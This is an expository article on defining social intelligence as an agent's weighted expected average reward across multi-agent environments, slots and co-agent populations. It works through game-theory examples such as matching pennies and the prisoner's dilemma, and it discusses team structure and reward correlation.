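# Defining social intelligence as expected performance across multi-agent environments and populations

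## What does it mean to define social intelligence as a score?

Social intelligence is the ability to do well in situations that involve other agents. Psychologists have tried to measure it in humans for about a century, and other researchers look for it in animals. Measuring it became pressing in artificial intelligence as researchers moved from programs that solve problems alone to systems in which several programs compete or work together. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) proposes defining social intelligence as a number, roughly the average reward an agent earns across a chosen set of situations with other agents from a chosen group. Most earlier work had identified it by a list of traits or tasks.

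### Traits and tasks

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike brought the term "social intelligence" into wide use. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into mechanical, abstract and social kinds, and described the social kind as the ability to understand and manage other people, "to act wisely in human relations". He remarked that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of it. He also sketched a test in which an examiner shows a child photographs of faces and asks which lady is worried, or which one the child would ask for help. But he doubted that pictures were enough, and thought that for most such abilities "a genuine situation with real persons is essential".

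Later testers mostly preferred the standardised conditions that Thorndike distrusted. According to *Social Intelligence* (2019), a Cambridge handbook chapter on the research since his article, most investigators took IQ as their model, as in the George Washington University Social Intelligence Test. In some tests, people put the parts of a story in order, choose the best ending for a joke or match an emotion to a face. With animals, experimenters may look for eye contact or for signs that an animal recognises itself in a mirror.

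Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that researchers chose these tasks because decades of experiments seemed to link them to social behaviour, rather than deriving them from a definition of social intelligence. The verbal definitions don't help much either, because they rely on terms ("wisely", "getting along") that themselves need defining. A task can indicate an ability without defining it, as a fever indicates infection. But checking how well it indicates the ability requires an independent measure of that ability, which researchers didn't have.

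The alternative is to put the agent among others and record how well it does. This is closer to what Thorndike thought necessary, and animal researchers already do something like it when they set out food that an animal can reach only with a partner. It also separates social intelligence from sociability, because a generous, outgoing agent that achieves little among others does not count as socially intelligent. But somebody has to decide what counts as doing well, in which situations, and among whom.

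### Agents, environments and rewards

The terms for making those decisions come from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines adjust their behaviour to rewards and punishments. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment is a game or task with fixed rules. At each step, the agent receives an observation from the environment and chooses an action. The rules then determine its reward, a number that measures how well it has just done. The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each possible action, based on all its observations, actions and rewards so far.

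Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, illustrate the scheme with a chimpanzee (the agent) in front of three buttons. At each step, a ball appears at random in one of three cells (the observation), and the chimpanzee presses a button (the action). If the button corresponds to the cell with the ball, the chimpanzee gets a banana (a reward of 1). Otherwise it gets nothing (a reward of 0).

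Because the ball moves at random, the reward from a single step is weak evidence of how good a policy is. We therefore compare policies by their expected reward, which is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. A chimpanzee that always presses the first button is right one time in three, so it can expect 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3 of a banana per step. One that always presses the matching button can expect a whole banana. One that attends to the ball on half of the steps and presses at random on the other half can expect 2/3. We can now rank the three policies without defining attention or understanding.

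### Two games

Nothing in the chimpanzee's environment depends on anyone else, but in matching pennies, perhaps the simplest competitive game, each player's reward depends on what the other does. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the table, the first number in each cell is player 1's reward and the second is player 2's.

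| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The players repeat the game many times, and each can see what the other did in the previous round. Suppose player 2 alternates between heads and tails. A player 1 who notices the pattern wins every round from then on, and its average reward climbs towards 1. If player 2 tosses a fair coin instead, the same player 1 has an expected reward of exactly 0, and so does a player 1 who always shows heads. An agent's expected reward therefore depends on the other player as well as on the agent and the rules.

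Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Many social situations are not zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to cooperate by keeping quiet or to blame the other. If both keep quiet, both serve a short sentence. If only one blames the other, the one who blames gets the shortest sentence and the one who keeps quiet gets the longest. If both blame each other, both serve a long sentence, though not the longest. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo number the sentences from 1 to 4, then rescale them in equal steps so that the shortest becomes a reward of 1 and the longest a reward of −1.

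| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: blame |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 1/3, 1/3 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: blame | 1, −1 | −1/3, −1/3 |

In a single round, a player gets a higher reward by blaming, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, blaming gives 1 instead of 1/3, and if the other blames, it gives −1/3 instead of −1. But if both players blame for this reason, each gets −1/3, when each could have had 1/3 if both had cooperated.

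When the game is repeated, players can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose player 2 cooperates in the first round and then copies player 1's previous move. If player 1 always blames, it gets 1 in the first round and −1/3 in every later round, so its average approaches −1/3 over a long game. If player 1 always cooperates, it averages 1/3. But if player 2 cooperates unconditionally, always blaming averages 1, while always cooperating still averages only 1/3. Which policy scores higher therefore depends on how the other player behaves.

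### Intelligence as a weighted sum

The idea of scoring an agent over many environments at once came from work on intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

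Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. If K(μ) is 3, the weight is 1/8, and if K(μ) is 10, the weight is 1/1,024, so the same reward counts 128 times as much in the simpler environment.

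E is infinite, so its environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well in simple environments, and they want the score to reflect that. They use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to show how the formula treats specialists. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is complex and has a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in any other, so its universal intelligence is very low.

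The cap on total reward also determines how early and late success are compared. In one of their examples, one agent earns 0.9 at every step from early on, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 at every step. The explorer's average is 0.36 after 100 steps, but about 0.94 after 1,000, which puts it ahead. With a capped total, each environment has its own weighting of early and late reward built in. The 2014 definition of social intelligence instead uses the average reward per step, normally over an unlimited run, which favours the explorer.

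Researchers have accepted the breadth of Legg and Hutter's definition more readily than its weights. No program can compute K exactly, so the formula cannot itself serve as a test, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into one is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object on more practical grounds. They estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would take about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the rest, "where more interesting things might happen".

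### Why other agents had to be added

Environments that contain other agents get very little weight, because a program that describes one must also describe the agents, which makes it long. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) put the probability that a randomly generated environment contains any social interaction at "almost 0" for most reference computers. They wrote that measuring intelligence this way might be like evaluating agents for Mars. They considered the omission serious because comparisons of children with chimpanzees had found the human advantage more in social problems than in physical ones.

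An early trial of a universal test added to the suspicion. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same tasks to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Each task was a small network of three to nine cells. Two objects, called Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards, and the player had to work out where to go. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random movement averages 0, the people scored 0.237 and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

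Since the researchers did not regard Q-learning as very intelligent, they concluded that the test was probably missing something. The result is limited evidence for this, because they had tuned the algorithm's settings on environments of the same kind, the sample was small, and each person made only 350 moves. They named social interaction and the chance to build on knowledge from one task to the next as things the test lacked, but the experiment could not separate their effects. It gave them little more than a reason to try environments with other agents.

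A test of social intelligence needs other agents with some ability of their own. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) ran first experiments with several learning programs in one environment. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, they point out that a setting is hardly social if the other agents are as responsive as a stone. Success among bacteria or sea sponges also isn't what anyone means by social intelligence. But the tester can't know how hard the test is without first knowing how able the other agents are, and that ability is what the test was meant to measure.

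### The 2014 definition

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo respond by making the choice of other agents an explicit part of the definition and leaving it open. They define an agent's social intelligence as the weighted average reward it can expect across a chosen set of environments, the positions it might hold in them, and the combinations of other agents it might meet there, with every weight stated explicitly. They call these other agents co-agents, whether they are partners or opponents. The definition yields no number until someone chooses the environments, co-agents and weights, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo name four ways in which the result depends on these choices.

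The score depends on which environments and co-agents the tester includes and how much weight each one gets. Suppose the environment is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the co-agents are the unconditional cooperator and the copier described above, weighted equally. Over a long game, the constant blamer averages 1 against the unconditional cooperator and −1/3 against the copier, or 1/3 overall. The constant cooperator earns 1/3 against both, so the two agents tie. Slightly increasing the unconditional cooperator's weight makes the blamer the more socially intelligent agent, and slightly decreasing it does the opposite.

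Whether the score reflects competition or cooperation depends on how the environment divides agents into teams that share rewards. A highly capable co-agent helps its teammates and hinders its opponents, so an agent can score high or low with the same group of co-agents.

The paper gives most weight to the abilities of the co-agents. It notes that lions are well prepared to predict the movements of zebras but may do worse with other prey. A high score among weak or predictable co-agents may reflect skills that are of little use among people.

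Together, these choices determine how far social intelligence differs from general intelligence. The definition allows environments with only one agent. A tester who used only those would be measuring solitary problem-solving, even though the score would be calculated with the same formula and called social intelligence.

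## How is the definition built, term by term?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives social environments low weight. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo avoid this by defining the environment separately from the agents in it. They describe a game as a set of empty slots, list the agents who might fill them, and average the evaluated agent's rewards over the possible combinations. Most of their notation specifies which combinations count and how much weight each one gets.

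### An environment without agents

An environment, μ, has a fixed number of slots, N(μ). A slot is one player's position in the game, such as white in chess or the prey in a chase. Noughts and crosses has two slots. RoboCup Soccer, a football competition for robots, has ten slots, five on each side, in the version described in the paper.

Definition 4 of the 2014 paper lists the observations, actions and rewards available to an agent in each slot. Two functions, one for observations and one for rewards, give the probability of each based on everything that has happened in the game so far. The definition also groups the slots into teams, whose members always receive identical rewards.

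In matching pennies, for example, an agent has three possible observations: the other player's last coin showed heads, it showed tails, or there has been no round yet. Both agents act before either receives a reward, and the reward function takes both actions as input.

An environment of this kind has a short description. The rules of chess are the same length whether beginners or champions play, so more capable co-agents don't reduce the game's weight.

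### Line-ups and open slots

A line-up, l, is an ordered list that assigns an agent to each slot in the game, and μ[l] is environment μ with that line-up in place. For two agents A and B, (A, B) and (B, A) are different line-ups, and in matching pennies A has opposite goals in the two. The same agent may appear twice, so (A, A) is a valid line-up in which A plays against a copy of itself.

A line-up pattern is a line-up with at least one slot still open. In the pattern (open, B), agent B fills slot 2, and slot 1 is open for a partner or opponent. Inserting agent A gives (A, B), and inserting agent C gives (C, B). A tester can therefore keep the other agents the same while changing the agent under evaluation. *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (Insa Cabrera, 2016), the doctoral thesis that restates the definition, gives a practical reason for open slots. Someone assessing a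 goalkeeper wants to see that agent in goal, but a list of complete line-ups would also put it in attack.

The idea of evaluating an agent by putting it in a vacant place on a team predates this definition. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) uses it to compare how well agents work with unfamiliar teammates when they can't agree on a strategy beforehand. The procedure draws a team, removes one member at random, and puts each of two candidates in the empty place in turn. After many repetitions, the candidate whose teams have the higher total score is the better teammate for that population and range of tasks.

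Without the open slot for the evaluated agent, it is unclear whose score the formula gives. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives a version that sums over complete line-ups and has no term for an evaluated agent. Read literally, this version measures how well the whole population does. In matching pennies with equal weight on both slots, the result is always 0 regardless of who plays, because one player's win is the other's loss.

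### The expected average reward

R_i(μ[l]) is the expected average reward of the agent in slot i when line-up l plays environment μ. The average is the agent's total reward over K steps divided by K, in the limit as K grows to infinity. The expectation covers any randomness in the agents or the environment.

Over an unlimited run, the opening moves don't affect the average, so the constant blamer's R is exactly −1/3 despite its one good round against the copier. The 2014 paper also includes an optional discount factor, γ, which makes each reward count γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.9, the first round has a weight of 0.1 in the average, and the blamer's R rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1/3) = −0.2. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo set γ to 1 (no discounting) unless they state otherwise.

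The undiscounted average does not exist for every agent. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies always shows heads, and player 1 shows heads for 1 round, tails for the next 10, heads for the next 100, and so on. Player 1's average keeps swinging between about 0.8 and −0.8, so this agent has no R. Discounting or a fixed number of steps would give it one.

### From one line-up to the full score

The definition of social intelligence builds up in four stages, which two simple agents can illustrate. Agent A always shows heads in matching pennies and always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Agent B always shows tails and always blames the other player. Both ignore their observations. Because their actions never change, their expected average reward in a line-up is the reward for a single round.

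Definition 5 fixes the line-up and varies the environment. It multiplies the agent's expected average reward in each environment by a weight for that environment, w_M(μ), and adds up the results:

Υ_i(l, M, w_M) = Σ w_M(μ) × R_i(μ[l]), summed over every environment μ in the set M.

Let M contain the two games, each with weight 1/2, and let the evaluated agent take slot 1. In matching pennies, slot 1 is the player who wins when the coins match. Four line-ups are possible.

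| Line-up (slot 1, slot 2) | Reward of slot 1 in matching pennies | Reward of slot 1 in prisoner's dilemma | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The same line-up may have to work for games of different sizes. If it has more agents than a game needs, the extra agents don't play. For example, a line-up of ten could fill a football match, but only its first two members would play noughts and crosses.

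Definition 6 instead fixes the environment and varies the co-agents. It covers every pattern that leaves slot i open and fills the other slots from the population Π, and gives each pattern a weight, w_L(l). Suppose Π consists of A and B in equal parts. In the prisoner's dilemma, A then scores 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (−1) = −1/3, and B scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1/3) = 1/3. In matching pennies, both score 0 because each matches one co-agent and fails to match the other.

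Definition 7 combines the two by summing over patterns within each environment and then summing over environments. A's score becomes 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (−1/3) = −1/6, and B's becomes 1/6. This is still a score for one slot, and it can include only games that have that slot, so an evaluation of slot 5 would have to leave out noughts and crosses.

Definition 8 removes the restriction by summing over the slots as well, with a weight w_S(i, μ) for slot i of environment μ:

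Υ(π, Π, w_L, M, w_M, w_S) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) × Σ_i w_S(i, μ) × Σ_l w_L(l) × R_i(μ[l ← π])

Here π is the evaluated agent, and l ← π is the pattern l with π inserted in its open slot. The first sum runs over the environments in M, the second over the slots of each environment, and the third over the patterns that leave slot i open and fill the other slots with agents from Π.

An agent's social intelligence score is a weighted sum over every combination of a game, a slot in it for the evaluated agent, and a way of filling the other slots with members of the population. Each term is the evaluated agent's average reward per step over endless play, multiplied by the weights of the game, the slot and the group of other agents. The score is relative to the five choices that follow π in the brackets.

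The sum over slots is a convenience, since a tester could instead treat "matching pennies as the matcher" and "matching pennies as the mismatcher" as two environments and always put the evaluated agent in slot 1. Insa Cabrera keeps the slots because writing out several versions of every game would be tedious. The thesis also requires each environment to have at least two slots, whereas the 2014 paper accepted one, so a tester can no longer build the whole score from solitary tasks. If a game rewards goals separately, the tester can weight them in the same way as everything else.

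### A population that reverses the ranking

With equal numbers of A and B in the population, and only slot 1 counting, B leads by 1/6 to −1/6. Now let A make up 90% of the population and B 10%, and change nothing else. The weighted sums in the table above give the new scores directly:

- A scores 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.50.
- B scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03.

A now scores well above B, although both agents behave as before and the games have the same rules and weights. If p is A's share of the population, A scores 5p/3 − 1 and B scores (1 − p)/3. They tie at 1/9 when p = 2/3, and A leads when p is larger.

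The reversal comes entirely from matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, blaming scores 2/3 more than cooperating against either co-agent, so B's advantage there is the same in every population. In matching pennies, an agent in slot 1 that always shows heads gains from each additional A it meets. It gains because it happens to make the same choice as the majority, without having worked out anything about the others.

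That luck disappears if the evaluated agent plays both sides, with a weight of 1/2 on each slot. In slot 2 of matching pennies, the evaluated agent wins when the coins differ, so A loses as the mismatcher whatever it gains as the matcher against the same population. Matching pennies now contributes 0 to both scores. The prisoner's dilemma is the same from either side, so its contribution doesn't change. When the population is 90% A, agent A scores 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B scores 1/2 × 0.867, or about 0.43.

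| Population | Slots that count | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | Slot 1 only | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% A, 10% B | Slot 1 only | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 50% A, 50% B | Both equally | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% A, 10% B | Both equally | 0.10 | 0.43 |

With equal slot weights, B leads by 1/3 in any mixture of the two agents. In the population with 90% A, A would lead again only if the matcher's slot had a weight above about 0.71.

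Slot weights can also lower the rank of an agent that does respond to others. The copier, for example, repeats its co-agent's previous move. An evaluated agent doesn't have to belong to the population, so the copier can be evaluated against equal numbers of A and B. In slot 1, it wins every round of matching pennies after the first and averages 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it scores 1/2, far above B's 1/6. In slot 2 of matching pennies, copying loses every round after the first, so with equal slot weights the copier's score falls to 0, below B's.

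### Separating the co-agents from the games

In its most general form, w_L could give every pattern a different weight in every game, which would leave the tester with far too many weights to specify. With a population of ten agents, a football match with ten slots has a billion patterns for each slot under evaluation. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reduce the task by making four assumptions about the weights. The first is a bookkeeping rule that sets the weight of a pattern equal to the combined weight of all the line-ups that could complete it. The thesis drops this assumption and weights patterns directly. The other three affect what a tester can express.

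Assumption 2 is that a pattern has the same weight in every environment. Assumption 3 is that an agent has the same weight in every position. Assumption 4 is that each agent in the population has its own weight, w_Π, and that a pattern's weight is the product of its agents' weights. In a game with three slots and a population of 90% A and 10% B, two A's have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, an A and a B have 0.09 in each order, and two B's have 0.01. These weights are the same as if each co-agent were drawn independently from the population. For the football match, this reduces the number of weights from a billion to ten.

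Proposition 1 rewrites Definition 8 in these terms. The proof replaces w_L with the product of agent weights, groups the environments by their number of slots, and changes the order of the sums. The score stays the same, but the weight of each set of co-agents is now outside the sum over games, so one list of agent weights works for any collection of games. This suits the authors, who want co-agents that can play in many environments and have little interest in those that can play in only one. They add that an agent's weight could depend on its own social intelligence, if somebody could estimate it.

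### What the assumptions exclude

Under Assumption 2, a tester who includes both chess and football cannot choose a chess champion as the opponent for chess and skilled footballers for football. If the champion has a large weight in chess, it has the same weight in football, where it may be useless. Assumption 3 imposes a similar restriction within a game. The tester can evaluate an agent only in goal by giving the other slots no weight, but a goalkeeper in the population is as likely to be placed in attack as in goal.

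Sensible evaluations can violate these assumptions. Stone and colleagues first draw a task and then a team whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum. The choice of co-agents therefore depends on the task, contrary to Assumption 2. The co-agents also depend on one another, contrary to Assumption 4, because a weak agent can be included only if its teammates are strong enough to compensate. The minimum score is useful because evaluators would learn little about the newcomer from a team that could never do the task.

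Assumption 4 also excludes partners who always appear together. For example, a three-slot game might have a population of four agents, where P1 trained with P2 and Q1 trained with Q2, and the tester wants the evaluated agent to join one of these two pairs. If all four agents have positive weights, the product of any two weights is also positive, so P1 must sometimes appear with Q1. If each weight is 1/4, the established pairs get only a quarter of the total weight, while half goes to pairs who didn't train together and a quarter to agents paired with their own copies.

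Whether this matters depends on how much agents rely on private conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that agents which learn together often settle on arbitrary habits that work within their own group but fail with outsiders. To measure the effect, they arrange the scores from a two-player game in a square table, with a row for each training run that supplied the first player and a column for each run that supplied the second. The diagonal holds the scores of partners who trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of partners who trained separately.

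Agents can score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with the ones they trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained by a standard reinforcement learning method to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, averaged 7.5 with the partner from their own training run and 1.6 with a partner from another run. In one kitchen layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, the average score was 145 with training partners and −81 with strangers.

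The Yokai figures came from twelve training runs. If all twelve have equal weight, the product rule puts 1/12 of the total on the diagonal, and the average is 1/12 × 7.5 + 11/12 × 1.6, or about 2.1. This average describes a crowd of strangers well enough, but gives very little information about established teams. Product weights can put everything on the diagonal only by giving one training run all the weight. The assumption makes almost no difference for some other agents. Chirra and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write Yokai players as computer programs, in independent sessions. These programs averaged 7.5 with their own copies and 7.3 with programs from other sessions, so the choice of partner hardly affected their scores.

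Even without the assumptions, Definition 8 would still have a related limit, because it places every evaluated agent among the same co-agents with the same weights. If a tester gave each agent its own training partner, Π would differ between agents, and the results would be values of different measures.

The exclusions that come from the assumptions are easier to undo. Definition 6 originally lets the weight of a pattern depend on the environment, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a single weight could cover each combination of game and other agents. A tester who wants champions only at chess, or established pairs only, can go back to that form. This requires a much longer list of weights and makes it harder to tell whether an agent's results differ between two games because of the rules or because of the other agents.

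### Keeping the score within bounds

The score is meaningful only if its sums are finite, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo require every reward, at every step, to lie between −1 and 1. An environment with another finite range can be rescaled to fit, as they did with the prison sentences. R is an average of rewards, so it also lies between −1 and 1.

Even when rewards are bounded, many small terms can add up to a large total. So the weights of the environments must add up to a constant, conveniently 1, and so must the weights of the slots within each environment and the weights of the patterns for each open slot. If the weights are also non-negative, as Insa Cabrera specifies, the score is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1, so it lies in that range too. Without that condition, weights of 3 and −2, which add up to 1, would give a score of 5 for rewards of 1 and −1. When M is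 infinite, the same conditions justify changing the order of the sums in Proposition 1.

The constants also keep large games from dominating by accident. If every slot had a weight of 1, a football match with ten slots would count five times as much as a game of chess. The product rule is even more sensitive to the number of slots. If the agent weights in a population add up to 2, the pattern weights add up to 2 in a game with two slots and to 2^9 = 512 in a game with ten. Their total stays the same across games of different sizes only if the agent weights add up to 1.

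These conditions do not determine how the rewards of one game should compare with those of another. When games use different scales, Insa Cabrera suggests normalising the rewards or replacing them with the agents' ranks within each game. Either choice can affect the result. Halving all the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma keeps them within the bounds and does not change how anyone should play, but it halves B's advantage in that game. When only slot 1 counts, A then overtakes B once A makes up 58% of the population instead of 67%.

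## How do teams and shared rewards make the measure competitive or cooperative?

An agent may earn rewards by beating others, working with them, or doing both at once. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo control this by dividing the slots into teams.

### Competing for rewards and sharing them

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo begin by informally defining competitive social intelligence (Definition 1) as the ability to perform best where other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence (Definition 2) as the ability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards. Many games call for both. A five-a-side footballer shares a result with four teammates and competes for it with five opponents. Even when everyone plays alone, two weak players may help each other against a strong one, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave open how cleanly a test can separate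 the two abilities.

Definition 3 puts two slots in the same team if and only if they receive identical rewards at every step. Read literally, this would make a team of two prisoners who always keep quiet, because each gets 1/3 in every round. In the thesis, Insa Cabrera rules this out by requiring the rewards to be identical whichever agents fill the slots. The two prisoners are then in different teams, because their rewards differ when only one of them blames the other.

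Some games reward each player separately even when the players are supposed to be on the same side. In these games, the thesis replaces each player's reward with the team's mean. If one predator earns 1 for catching the prey and its two partners earn nothing, they each receive 1/3.

Averaging rewards within a team can remove the conflict between individual and shared interests in the prisoner's dilemma. If we put both prisoners in one team, each gets 1/3 when both cooperate, 0 when only one blames the other, and −1/3 when both blame. An agent that switches from blaming to cooperating therefore gains 1/3 whatever the other does.

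Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo build teams into the rules to give even simple agents a reason to cooperate. If nothing links the agents' rewards, they may have no reason to compete or cooperate. Limiting the total reward encourages competition, but the agents then have to form alliances by themselves in order to cooperate, which is unlikely if they have little social ability.

### Balancing the rewards of unequal teams

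The symbol τ (tau) stands for the division of slots into teams. A zero-sum game is purely competitive if every slot is its own team, and any game is purely cooperative if all the slots form a single team. With two or more teams of several members each, agents cooperate within their team and compete with the others.

A game with unequal teams can still be zero-sum if each member of the larger team has smaller gains and losses. Suppose slots 1 and 2 play against slots 3, 4 and 5. If the pair earns 1/4 each, their total is 1/2, so the other three must get −1/6 each. A purely cooperative game can't be zero-sum in any useful way, because identical rewards that add up to zero must all be zero.

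Requiring rewards to sum to zero affects the score. In a zero-sum chase with one prey and three predators, when the prey loses 1, each predator gains only 1/3. With equal slot weights, an agent's success as the prey counts three times as much as its success in any one predator slot. The tester could adjust the slot weights to correct for this, or drop the zero-sum condition.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's own version of the predator-prey chase isn't zero-sum by the paper's definition, although the prey's interests are exactly opposed to the predators'. Three predators pursue one prey on a four-by-four grid for six steps, and they win if one of them catches it. Rewards come only at the last step, when each agent on the winning side gets 6 and each agent on the losing side gets −6, so each agent averages 1 or −1 per step. The four agents' averages add up to 2 after a catch and −2 after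 an escape, rather than 0.

### Measuring the mixture

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo place a game on a scale from competition to cooperation using its slot reward dependency, an average of the correlations between the rewards of different slots. A correlation of 1 means two rewards rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. A correlation of 0 means the rewards have no linear relation, though they may still depend on each other in a more complicated way.

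The calculation puts an evaluated agent in slot i and varies the co-agents. For each line-up, it takes the expected average rewards of slot i and another slot j, and it then correlates the two slots' rewards across line-ups (Definition 18). Definition 19 averages this correlation over the evaluated agents. Definition 20 then averages the result over all pairs of slots, weighting each pair by the product of its two slot weights.

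Teammates have identical rewards, so their correlation is 1. When two teams have exactly opposed rewards, opponents have a correlation of −1. In both cases, the rewards must vary between line-ups, because a correlation with a constant is undefined. With equal slot weights, the average correlation is therefore the number of teammate pairs minus the number of opponent pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

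| Environment | Pairs of teammates | Pairs of opponents | Slot reward dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One prey, three predators | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One Pac-Man, four ghosts | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Five-a-side football | 20 | 25 | −1/9 |

The value for Pac-Man, the arcade game in which a player collects pills in a maze while ghosts give chase, is only approximate. The points Pac-Man collects aren't taken from the ghosts, so the two sides' rewards are not exact opposites. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo treat them as exact opposites to get an estimate, and conclude that the game leans slightly towards cooperation.

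The paper's formula gives (20 − 25)/45 = −1/9 for football, not the 0 stated in the paper and repeated in the thesis two years later. The result is slightly negative because each footballer has four teammates and five opponents. Counting each slot as its own teammate would give 0, but the formula leaves those pairs out. Including them would also change matching pennies from −1 to 0 and the chase from 0 to 1/4, so this can't be the rule used elsewhere in the paper.

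The paper describes football as offering competition and cooperation to the same extent, but this is slightly off on this measure. A match between two equal teams with n players in total has a value of −1/(n − 1), which is never zero. For ordinary football, with eleven players a side, the value is −1/21.

A bigger difficulty is that very different games can have the same average correlation. In any zero-sum game with ten players, the other nine players' rewards always add up to the negative of one's own. If everyone's rewards vary by the same amount, one's correlations with the other nine must add up to −1, so their average is −1/9. Five-a-side football reaches this average with four correlations of 1 and five of −1, while a contest where all ten play for themselves may reach it with nine correlations of −1/9. Only football requires teamwork, so a tester who wants to know whether a game involves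 cooperation has to look at the correlation for each pair of players.

Slot weights can also produce a misleading value. Suppose the tester wants to evaluate agents only as predators and gives the prey's slot a weight of 0. The average then excludes every pair that includes the prey, leaving three pairs of teammates and a slot reward dependency of 1. The chase counts as purely cooperative, although the prey is still trying to escape the predators.

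### When the agents decide

In the prisoner's dilemma, the slot reward dependency can take any value from −1 to 1, because the rules alone don't determine whether the players' rewards rise together. Both extremes can occur with the same co-agents. The table compares two evaluated agents over a long game, with a population consisting of an unconditional cooperator and a constant blamer. One evaluated agent is another unconditional cooperator, and the other is the copier, which repeats its co-agent's last move. Each cell gives the evaluated agent's average reward and then the co-agent's.

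| Evaluated agent | With the cooperator | With the blamer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1/3, 1/3 | −1, 1 | −1 |
| Copier | 1/3, 1/3 | −1/3, −1/3 | 1 |

An evaluated agent that always cooperates gets a lower reward with the blamer than with the cooperator, while its co-agent gets a higher one. If the evaluated agent is the copier, both players get lower rewards in the match with the blamer, so the copier's policy makes their rewards positively correlated even though they are on different teams. If half the evaluated agents are copiers and half are unconditional cooperators, the average correlation is 0. Larger populations can also give intermediate correlations for a single agent.

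Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this range an advantage, because the agents can move between competition and cooperation during play. In most of the other games they examine, the division into teams determines beforehand whether agents compete or cooperate. But the range also means that we can't call the repeated prisoner's dilemma competitive or cooperative on this scale without saying who is playing.

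### Separating common from opposed interests

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), the economist Ehud Kalai and the computer scientist Adam Kalai show how to do this from the rules alone. They split any two-player game into a part in which the players have identical rewards and a part in which their rewards are equal and opposite. In the first part, each player receives the mean of the two original rewards. In the second, each receives the difference between their original reward and that mean. For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the split is as follows.

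| Actions | Common part, for each player | Opposed part, player 1 and player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 blames | 0 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 blames, player 2 cooperates | 0 | 1, −1 |
| Both blame | −1/3 | 0, 0 |

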